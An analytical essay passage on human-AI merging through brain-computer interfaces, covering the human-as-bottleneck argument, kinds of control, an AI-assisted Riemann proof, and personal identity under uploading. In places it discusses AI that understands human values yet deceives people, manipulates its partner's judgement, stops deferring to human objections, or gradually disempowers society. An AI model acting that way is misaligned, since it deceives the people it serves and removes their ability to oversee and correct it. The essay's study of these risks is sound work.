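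A device that only reads from the brain avoids this danger, although an AI could still use it to learn a great deal about the user's psychology. But Musk's third layer can't be read-only, because its answers have to appear in the person's mind as thoughts. The more closely a merger matches Urban's description, the harder it is for the person to tell which thoughts came from the AI, and so to notice if something is wrong. Urban expects a giant "brain security" industry to develop in response. It could help keep intruders out, but it would be less useful against a misaligned AI that the person had deliberately let in.

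### The person as a bottleneck

Even a safe link might not stay in use. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would do them good.

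A fifth possibility is to combine human and AI in a single entity. Yampolskiy accepts that this might give people an advantage at first. But he argues that as the AI improves and the brain stays the same, the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". The system eventually drops it, explicitly or in effect, because the person can no longer keep up or contribute anything of value.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how strong the pressure to drop the human could become. Suppose a person keeps a share *h* of the work, measured by how long each step would take a human, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster. Compared with a person working alone, the pair is faster by a factor of:

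1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If the machine is 1,000 times faster than the person and the person keeps 1 per cent of the work, the two together are 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,000), or about 91, times faster than the person alone. In a job that would take one person 100 hours, the machine does 99 hours' worth in about six minutes and the person spends an hour on the rest, whereas the machine alone could do the whole job in six minutes.

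| Share of the work the person keeps | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Once the machine is this fast, improving it further barely helps the pair, but improving the person helps more. An implant that doubled the person's speed would raise the pair's figure from 91 to about 167, but the machine alone would still be six times as fast as the pair. Companies or armies that compete on speed would therefore gain most by reducing the human share of the work.

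Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, finds a similar limit by considering consent instead of speed. Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically the user's only if the brain does the processing that determines consent. The brain must also handle whatever passes between it and the machine, so the amount a person can genuinely approve is limited, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura suggests raising this limit by adding laboratory-grown brain tissue, at some risk to the user's identity. The limit follows almost directly from the assumption, but anyone who rejects the assumption has to explain how people can consent to things their brains have not considered.

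Kurzweil has accepted part of the bottleneck argument. According to the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wrote in 2001 that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades. An uploaded person might avoid the problem by running on faster hardware, if the upload were still the same person.

### Reasons to keep the slower partner

The calculation assumes that the machine sits idle while the person works and that speed is what matters. But a machine could work on other parts of the job while someone considered a decision. People could also keep only the decisions about the work's aims. If a project contained 100,000 hours of human work and a person spent one hour choosing its aims, a machine 1,000 times faster would finish the rest in 100 hours, so the human hour would add only 1 per cent to the total time.

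A small human share can therefore be important without slowing the pair much. But the person then has to trust the machine with the other 99,999 hours of work, which is reasonable only if the machine already has the right aims. If the person checks enough of the work not to need that trust, the pair becomes slow again.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares a human-AI hybrid to a flying machine built around a bird, where the bird would only slow down a flight from New York to London. His guest Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in human society often depends on political and social skills that people evolved to have. He added that developers already build AI around humans, since they train it on text and video that people made. This is a good reason to expect AI to contain a lot of human knowledge, but it doesn't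 show that a living person would remain useful once the AI had learned it. Buterin acknowledged that competition might remove the human advantage in the long run.

Governments could try to preserve the human share by law. Wiblin asked whether they could ban AI that works without a human partner, and thought it would be a "heavy lift". The idea has some precedent, since societies already accept slow procedures for the sake of human judgement. Countries spend weeks on elections because they want voters to choose, even though a computer could pick a government in a fraction of a second. But a rule for hybrids would have to bind every serious competitor, and inspectors would have to distinguish people who make decisions from people who merely approve them. If governments could enforce such a rule, they could just as well require human approval for the major decisions of a separate AI.

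People might also accept the delay because they value making decisions themselves. Buterin dislikes the idea of humans living as pets, even if the machines treat them well, and says many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. Wiblin was less troubled, because he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what the adults around him were doing. Those who agree with Buterin have a good reason to want a merger, but that reason concerns human agency, not whether the AI would be safe.

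### Better data about what people want

BCIs may do more for safety as measuring instruments. Someone answering questions at a keyboard for half an hour produces a limited amount of text, but Long suggests that a brain recording made at the same time could show how the person reacted to each question, and that developers could train an AI to reproduce some of the person's thinking as well as the answers. One commenter on his article imagines separate scores for how funny, gross or exciting a person finds something, which few people could report all at once. Some of the relevant brain structures are deep and hard to record, and researchers would still have to learn which signals correspond to which feelings. Facial expressions and pupil size might provide some of the same information more cheaply, but the safety researchers Long spoke to knew of no work that used them.

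More data would help only if an AI's ignorance of human values were a large part of the problem. A comment in the forum discussion *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* rejects the view that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand what people value. An AI could understand people's values very well without acting on them, as a good con artist does.

Very detailed data might even weaken Russell's safeguard. Another commenter on Long's article notes that an AI built on Russell's model stops deferring to people once it can predict them accurately. That does no harm if the predictions are right, but an AI that was wrongly confident in its predictions might ignore people's objections to its mistakes.

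### Symbiosis without implants

Humans and AI could also adapt to each other while remaining separate. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that people cannot simply impose fixed values on a superintelligence, because it would eventually want to revise them. They propose that humans and AI develop shared values, a process they call "co-alignment".

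Zeng and colleagues propose combining outside oversight with motives built into the AI. Automated tools would find and explain differences between the AI's values and human ones, and humans would make the final decision. Developers would also give the AI a sense of self, then teach it to infer what others feel and to care about their interests. Zeng and colleagues compare this training to raising a child and want it to begin while AI is still weak enough to control. People would have obligations too, such as respecting the privacy of advanced AI.

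Co-alignment improves on Musk's plan by dealing directly with the AI's aims, but it is still far from a working method. Zeng and colleagues cite early studies in which empathy led artificial agents to put others' interests first, but they also warn that an AI that understands people well could use that understanding to deceive them. Their plan also leaves a conflict unresolved, because humans have the final say but must also let their values evolve alongside the AI's. A persuasive superintelligence might therefore reach agreement mainly by changing the humans. Zeng and colleagues accept that there is "no guarantee" that humans and superintelligence would live in harmony.

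### Alignment has to come first

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the comments on niplav's article, doubts that brain-computer interfaces are a good way to create aligned AI. He says the idea "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". An AI that was already aligned could develop the link later, if people still wanted one.

Shulman is right that merging with a separately trained AI presupposes alignment. A brain link gives the AI no reason to adopt the person's aims, and if the AI's aims are bad, the link gives it better access to the person. The main exception is a prosthesis that learns what to want from its user's brain. Nobody has built one, and its designers would still face the alignment problem, because they would have to keep a learning system much more capable than the cortex faithful to what the user values.

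Even if an AI acted perfectly on what the person merged with it wanted, the joined system would be only as safe as that person. Yampolskiy points out that humans in control of an AI can give it contradictory or malicious orders. Musk hopes that billions of merged people would restrain one another, but they could do so only if their AIs already acted on what they wanted.

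## What control a person keeps when working with a superior mind

Even if developers solve alignment and the AI in a joined system wants what is good for its human partner, the person might still have little control over what the two of them do. Loving parents make nearly all of a small child's decisions, and a well-meaning superintelligence could end up doing the same for an adult.

### Four kinds of control

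People who write about merging often use "control" or "agency" for four different things: starting an action, understanding it, being able to stop it, and still approving of it after learning what it involves and thinking it over.

A person can start a process, understand it, be able to stop it or endorse it, and can have any one of these kinds of control without the other three. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the boy enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood, but he doesn't understand the spell, can't stop the broom and regrets what he did. An engineer trapped below a failing dam may understand exactly why it is failing without having caused the failure, wanting it or being able to stop it. A guard beside a chemical plant's emergency button can stop the plant even if he had no part in starting it, knows no chemistry and disapproves of what it makes. Adults who are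 glad that their parents had them vaccinated as babies endorse something they did not start or understand and could not have prevented.

A design can preserve one kind of control without preserving the others. An implant that sends a person's orders to an AI agent lets them start tasks. An off switch lets them stop the machine, but it doesn't undo what the machine has already done, and it is little use to someone who can no longer manage without the machine. A third kind of control is endorsement, meaning that the person approves of what the machine does. This is the easiest kind for a clever adviser to produce, though it may seem the most important if the machine is benevolent.

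### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A recent piece of mathematics shows that even an expert in a successful collaboration can have some of these kinds of control without the others. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with an internal version of the company's AI, Claude, from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He released a proof on 20 November.

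Alpöge supplied the initial direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he says he guided the two of them to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

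His guidance probably mattered. In August 2026, Claude had produced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Anthropic describes the result as the unintended by-product of a request, and says Claude could not resolve the hypothesis. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since the model may have improved between August and November.

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading one line a second without stopping would take about 197 days. Alpöge also had a machine write the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, but the draft passed 250,000 pages and he did not release it. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

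Alpöge had started the work and could have stopped it at any point. On the day of the announcement, he fully endorsed the result but understood only part of it. Some colleagues objected. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

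### Why people can rely on a proof they have not read

Mathematicians could accept the proof anyway because they did not have to trust Claude. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

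The proof checker Lean can't check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the one people care about. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that reviewers therefore began by comparing Alpöge's statement with the expert-reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main shared mathematics library. They also had to make sure that the code contained no hidden assumptions. A person who wants to rely on the result has to understand what it states and why the checker is sound, but not the 17 million lines of code in between.

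This form of control works well for anyone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but less well for people who want to know why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that the computer's verdict would very probably satisfy him too. But when asked in effect whether he understood the proof, he answered "Not yet", in WGCU's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof.

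People gained some of that understanding within two weeks. A team in Zagreb used its own AI platform to turn the code into a readable article with a clearer logical structure, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument that built on other people's simplifications of the proof. OpenAI had published a weaker result in October with a 49-page proof, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he could summarise that argument in half a page.

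People can fail to understand a machine's result at first and come to understand it later, sometimes with help from the same kind of machine that produced it. This understanding is real because they can check a short argument for themselves, whoever wrote it. But some machine-made results may have no short explanation, and people who fall behind on many results at once will have to choose which ones to study.

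For Fermat's Last Theorem, the order was the opposite, and people had the explanation before Claude verified the proof in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that Claude took eleven days to turn a proof mathematicians had known since the 1990s into some 14 million lines of verified code. The two pieces of code are similar in length.

### Choices that no program can check

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, works because mathematicians agree on the rules of inference and can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody has an equivalent tool for deciding whether to have children, change careers or rewrite a constitution. When people choose how to live or govern, much of the difficulty lies in working out what they want.

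Suppose a woman takes an AI's advice to leave her city for a job elsewhere, and ten years later she is happy there. She can't compare her life with the one she would have had if she had stayed. The move has also changed her friends, her habits and her idea of a good life, so the advice has partly shaped how she judges it. The problem is worse for a whole society, because a country can't run two constitutions side by side for fifty years, and even if it could, its citizens would disagree about which one had done better.

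People can still check parts of these decisions by scoring an AI's forecasts, auditing the sums in a budget and asking a second AI to look for mistakes. But a second AI's opinion is a weaker check than a second Lean kernel. All the kernels apply the same agreed rules, so a disagreement reveals an error. Two AI systems that learned from similar text may share a mistaken view of what makes a life go well, and then their agreement would prove little.

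Without a checker, a person must rely on their own judgement to decide whether to endorse the machine's advice, so it is important to know how working with AI affects that judgement.

### How an AI's bias becomes a person's

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), by the neuroscientists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one, people briefly saw an array of 12 faces and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The first group chose "sad" about 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those answers. The network amplified the group's slight bias, choosing "sad" about 65 per cent of the time.

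A new group then did the task with the network. Each participant gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two disagreed, participants switched about 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for people who saw another person's answer instead. More importantly, the answers participants gave before seeing the network's answer moved from an even split to about 56 per cent "sad", so participants had absorbed the bias and were applying it on their own.

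In another of the experiments, an accurate algorithm instead improved people's own judgements. But participants who worked with a biased system often underestimated how much it had influenced them, so a person can't easily tell from their own experience whether a system is accurate or biased.

These were quick judgements with nothing at stake, and a shift of six percentage points is modest. People may hold their moral or political convictions more firmly than their impressions of faces. But the network gave only one-word answers, whereas a superintelligence could give reasons and would know its partner well. If the AI means well, its influence might be mostly an improvement. However, the person would probably approve of the influence whether or not the AI meant well, so their endorsement would be weak evidence that it was good.

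ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype described in *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026), could test how much control people feel they keep when a machine speaks as them. It transcribes what a user says, has a language model rewrite it and plays the result through the user's avatar, in either a clone of the user's voice or a robotic one. In the planned experiment, participants will discuss moral dilemmas while the AI repeats their point, improves it or argues for the opposite conclusion. They will then rate how far they felt they were the speaker and the author of what the avatar said.

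Zhang and colleagues have no results from users yet, and their prototype takes about 11.6 seconds to respond. But they cite earlier findings that people sometimes remember an AI's contributions as their own. If the same happens with reversed arguments in a familiar voice, a person could come to endorse a view because they seem to remember defending it.

### When a person makes the pair worse

Keeping a person involved can also make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the standard evidence from before the current generation of AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

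| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Human-AI pairs against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Human-AI pairs against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it. The pair tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two, but not when the AI was. In one bird-identification experiment, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging reviews too often overruled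 the AI when it was right.

People using a language model can still do much worse than the model does alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some participants left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion. Those models are now several generations old, and a newer one might draw out the missing details by asking better questions. But it could not get more people to accept a correct answer without influencing them more.

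A person who overrules a superior mind whenever they disagree will often make the result worse, but if they always defer, they keep the right to decide without ever using it. Accepting worse results can be reasonable. Few people would mind an AI having the last word on hotel reviews, but many would accept some extra mistakes in their own lives to keep making their own choices.

### Skills that fade

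A person's ability to stop a machine depends partly on what they can still do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

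The study was observational, so other changes, such as different patients or a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, doctors who switched off their assistant were worse off than if they had never had one.

In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI users were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. AI users who asked for explanations generally learned more than those who had the assistant write the code.

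People can lose a skill without losing control. Most people can't grow their own food, but they keep a great deal of control over their lives because they can choose between shops. Losing the skill of evaluating an adviser is more serious, because people need it to decide whether to change advisers. The learners who asked for explanations suggest that people can avoid this loss with some effort.

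### AI as part of the self

In May 2026, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou argued in *Position* that developers should treat AI as part of the self and stop thinking of safety as restraint from outside. People already use AI to direct their attention, weigh options and form beliefs, so an overseer who waits for a finished output intervenes too late. Their proposal, "cognitive co-regulation", tries to preserve human agency within a close partnership by designing it so that the person and the AI constrain each other. The person sets goals, makes value judgements and interprets the context, while the AI finds patterns, combines information and explores alternatives.

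Gutoreva and colleagues object to "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over the evaluation of ideas without adopting any new practice to keep their judgement active. They accept that people may lose some skills, as also happened with writing and calculators. As safeguards, they suggest requiring the AI to justify its conclusions, signal its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These safeguards would probably have helped Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who learned most when they asked for explanations.

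The proposal is weaker on how to tell a healthy partnership from a hollow one. One suggested measure of coupling is mutual information, the amount that one party's decisions reveal about the other's. If P stands for the person's decisions and M for the machine's:

I(P; M) = H(P) − H(P|M)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the machine's decisions reduces uncertainty about the person's. It shows how closely the two are coupled, but not who is leading. Suppose the machine says yes to half of a series of yes-or-no decisions. If the person always copies it, knowing the machine's answer removes all uncertainty about the person's, so the mutual information is one bit per decision. It is also one bit if the person reasons independently and always agrees, or does the opposite every time out of spite.

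Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would expose someone who only copies the AI. But someone who keeps rejecting good advice, like the people judging hotel reviews, could also get a high score.

More fundamentally, co-regulation needs a person whose judgement adds something. The division of labour works while people judge values and context better than the AI does. If a superintelligence became better at that too, even at predicting what its partner would endorse after long reflection, people might still have the right to judge for themselves, but that right could no longer rest on the claim that the pair works best when they do. If AI shapes attention before conscious thought begins, as Gutoreva and colleagues argue, it also shapes the judgement that is supposed to regulate it.

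### A mandate that the person can revoke

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, takes a more legal approach. His theory concerns assistants that accompany someone all day and act without waiting for instructions. Such an assistant must decide whether to act at all, which he calls the activation problem. In his example, an assistant notices a critical warning at its user's workplace, a health alert that the user has not moved for hours, and a burst of family messages about a school event. It should raise the warning first, hold the health alert until the user takes a break, and summarise the messages later. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they would come first.

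When the machine chooses when to act, a person loses some control over starting things. Ferreira tries to compensate with control over stopping them. His "symbiotic" agent acts under a standing mandate, an authorisation that sets out what it may do on someone's behalf and that the person can revoke. The agent should also record what it did, including when it decided to do nothing. This record is valuable because people can't easily object to a message they never saw.

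Ferreira also separates the principal, the person an agent acts for, from the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. Revoking the agent's mandate ends its authority to act for the person, while shutting the agent down ends its operation. Different parties can hold these two powers, and the theory makes it possible to state precisely who holds each. The framework has no experimental results, so whether an assistant built this way would leave people with more control remains untested.

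Even a perfect right to revoke an assistant's mandate helps only people who can tell when to use it. Someone whose assistant filters their messages, estimates their mood and chooses when to interrupt them will judge it largely on information it selected. They could read the record of its decisions, but with thousands of small decisions a day, the record would soon be too long to read, like 17 million lines of Lean, and there would be no program to check it. They might use a second assistant to read it, but they would then have to judge that assistant too. Revoking the mandate also becomes harder as their own skills fade.

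### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society as a whole even if everyone kept some control over their own assistant. It says this could happen through a long series of decisions that each look sensible, without any AI seizing power or deceiving anyone.

They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. This dependence gives people influence beyond their formal rights, since they can strike, ignore ideas or refuse to serve.

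AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens wherever it replaces human workers. A company that automates can cut its costs, so its competitors have to follow. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten more than half its budget. If taxes on wages provided only 2 per cent and taxes on automated companies provided the rest, a strike would barely affect the budget, and the government would have more reason to please the companies than the citizens.

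Changes in one area also spread to others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them, and governments can use AI-made media to win support for those rules. Ordinarily, one institution can correct another that is failing, as when voters rein in companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken all of these institutions at once, until people could no longer regain control. Because the loss would be slow, there might never be a moment when everyone agreed it was time to resist.

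### Replies to the argument

An older idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which he examined in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), offers some reassurance. People with aligned AI could use it to pursue a similar version of most strategies that others could use to gain influence. If they start with most of the world's resources, they could then keep most of their influence. Their AI assistants would warn them about gradual disempowerment, negotiate agreements to prevent it, and invest for them.

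This reply is strong if everyone has such an assistant and something to bargain with. It is weaker for people who own little and live mainly from their work, because they lose bargaining power when their work loses its value. Assistants that each serve one person might also recommend the choices that cause the problem. For example, a good adviser may tell a factory owner to automate because everyone else is doing so. To avoid this, the assistants would have to arrange an agreement that binds all the competitors, which superhuman negotiators might manage where people have failed.

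States may also treat people well for reasons other than needing their labour. Most pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, yet governments compete for their support because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. These cases show that institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway had a working democracy before it found oil. A country that built its institutions first may be able to keep them, which is a reason to strengthen them before people's work loses its value.

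Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that AI will weaken people's control than that people will lose it permanently. Companies and governments do respond to those they depend on, and AI will reduce how much they depend on most people. Whether people permanently lose control depends on how well laws, voting and ownership hold up as that dependence falls. The cases of pensioners and oil states can't settle this, because neither involves a workforce more capable than any human one.

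### Would merged people escape?

Merging seems a natural answer to gradual disempowerment. If people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, they could join with the machines that institutions do need. An economy run by human-AI pairs would still depend on beings that are partly human, who could strike, vote and refuse to cooperate.

That works only if the human part of each pair is needed. According to the bottleneck argument, a merged system that competes on speed gains from giving its human part less to do. A company would then need the human only until the AI could work alone, just as it needs a lorry driver only until the lorry can drive itself. Merging would have moved the problem from society into the person, where it would be harder to see. Job losses are visible when a factory replaces its workers, but a merged person whose AI side made nearly every decision might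 still feel that those decisions were their own, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants felt about their judgements of the faces.

Merging could still help if it improved the person's understanding and judgement along with their output. A mathematician who could follow Claude's argument as fast as Claude produced it would not have to wait for someone else to write the six-page version. No current implant can do this.

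Advocates could look for evidence of real control in a joined system by withholding the person's contribution from a random sample of decisions, with the person's consent. If the system made the same choices without it, the person had no influence on them, however involved they felt. If the choices differed, the person did have influence, and could then consider whether they endorsed its effects, preferably while disconnected and with people who had never merged. Even that judgement would not be conclusive, because years of partnership might have changed what they wanted.

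## Whether the merged being is still the same person

Someone who merges with a machine to live longer or think better benefits only if they still exist afterwards. The philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the problem with an imaginary shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design. It sells Human Calculator, which gives customers the mathematical ability of a savant, and Zen Garden, which gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. If clinical trials go well, the shop will soon sell Merge, a series of enhancements that augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years.

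In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) ask whether anyone should buy Merge, even if it is medically safe. They argue that an enhancement benefits a person only if that person survives it. To survive, a person must keep their essential properties, the ones without which they would cease to exist. Philosophers disagree deeply about what these are. Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter, because an upload with all of a customer's memories would believe it was the customer whether or not it was. Nobody can therefore say whether Merge would extend a customer's life or end it.

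Someone might still buy Merge to leave a brilliant successor behind, as parents sacrifice for their children, but most advocates of merging hope to enjoy the results themselves.

### Four theories of the person

According to brain-based materialism, a person is essentially their body and brain, and thinking can't move to another material. If so, Merge kills the customer at some point during the five years, when too little of the brain remains. Schneider calls this "brain drain" in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan's interview with her. The theory gives no date for the death, and the customer's family might notice nothing. Brain drain is less of a threat to people who add a chip to a brain that stays whole.

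If a person is essentially an immaterial soul, the customer survives only if the soul stays with the enhanced system. The soul might follow the customer's thoughts to the cloud, or it might leave in the third year. Someone who believes in souls would need a reason to expect the soul to stay, and engineers can't provide one.

Psychological continuity is the theory most favourable to Merge. On this view, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one stage of life to the next, and software could in principle preserve all of these. However, Merge also augments the mind, and Turner and Schneider warn that drastic changes to memory or personality could break the continuity. Transferring a mind unchanged would therefore be safer than also making it superintelligent.

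The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd add that a person needs an integrated story of their own life. Turner and Schneider apply this to lifelogs, which record someone's experiences from their own point of view. A device that brings back lost memories, as Otto's notebook does, could strengthen psychological continuity. But if software also arranges the memories into a story, the result may be a biography rather than an autobiography. On this version of the theory, even a merger without surgery could weaken a person if the AI interpreted their memories for them.

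On the no-self view, which has roots in Buddhism and David Hume's philosophy, there is no lasting self to survive or die. A customer can decide on other grounds, such as how happy the resulting being would be. But this view also removes Merge's main attraction, because nobody would live longer.

Philosophers are far from agreeing on what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited in Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), 34 per cent favoured a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view, and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond either. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards saying the traveller survives and 31 per cent towards saying the traveller dies.

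| Theory | Merge, over five years | Scan the brain, then destroy it | Scan the brain and keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | The customer dies | The customer dies | The customer lives on, and the upload is someone else |
| Soul | Depends on where the soul goes | Depends on where the soul goes | The soul presumably stays with the living body |
| Psychological continuity | The customer survives if memories and character carry over | The same | Disputed, because two beings qualify |
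| No self | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die | Nobody to survive or die |

### Copies

Chalmers imagines that engineers upload a man called Dave without harming his brain, so that two conscious beings exist, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that DigiDave is not Dave, because BioDave is the original and keeps Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave.

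One reply is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Whether someone has survived then depends on what happened to somebody else. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) shows how odd this becomes when engineers load one customer's mind onto two computers. If both uploads were the customer, they would have to be identical to each other, since *a* = *b* and *a* = *c* imply *b* = *c*. But they are two beings, who may soon be thinking different things, and neither has a better claim to be the customer. Defenders of psychological continuity therefore usually add that a person survives only if the continuity does not branch. The customer would then survive being uploaded to one computer but not to two, and a technician could end the customer's existence by making a second copy without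 touching the first.

In Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), the copy is harder to spot. Everyone grows up with a small computer in the skull, the jewel, which receives the same signals as the brain. A device called the teacher corrects the jewel until its responses match the brain's exactly. In adulthood, before the brain declines, surgeons hand control of the body to the jewel and remove the brain. The narrator has put off the operation when his body stops obeying him. The teacher has failed, the jewel's thoughts no longer match the brain's, and he realises that he is the jewel. The brain, still in control, goes ahead with the operation and dies. The jewel takes over the body, and everyone else believes that the same person has lived on without a break.

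If the jewel was conscious all along, two minds shared one skull and the surgeons killed one of them. Friends and relatives couldn't have known, because both minds would have said the same things. A version of Merge that trained a complete copy in the cloud before switching off the brain would have the same problem, however long the training took.

### Whether a mind is a program

Many advocates of merging compare the mind to software, which can run on one machine as well as another. Turner and Schneider object that a program is a list of instructions, which is abstract like an equation and has no location in space or time. They argue that a person can't be a program, because minds cause things to happen in the physical world and time passes for them.

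The objection applies to programs as lists of instructions, but advocates can reply that they mean a running program, which takes time, uses electricity and can steer a robot. This answers the objection but doesn't solve the problem of copies, because two servers can run the same program, and each run is a separate process.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers' best case for survival never involves two complete minds. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months no tissue is left. If Dave*ₙ* is the man after *n* months, the argument runs:

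1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If each is the same person as the one before, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing one small part killed the patient. Surgeons could make the parts as small as single neurons, and then losing one neuron would have to be fatal, but people lose neurons all the time and survive. At an even pace, Merge would replace about 1.7 per cent of the brain a month, so the argument applies to it if the new parts work exactly like the old ones.

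Chalmers argues in a similar way that Dave would stay conscious throughout. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, Dave would at some point insist that colours looked as vivid as ever while he saw almost none. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe. He assumes that circuits can imitate neurons perfectly, which nobody has shown.

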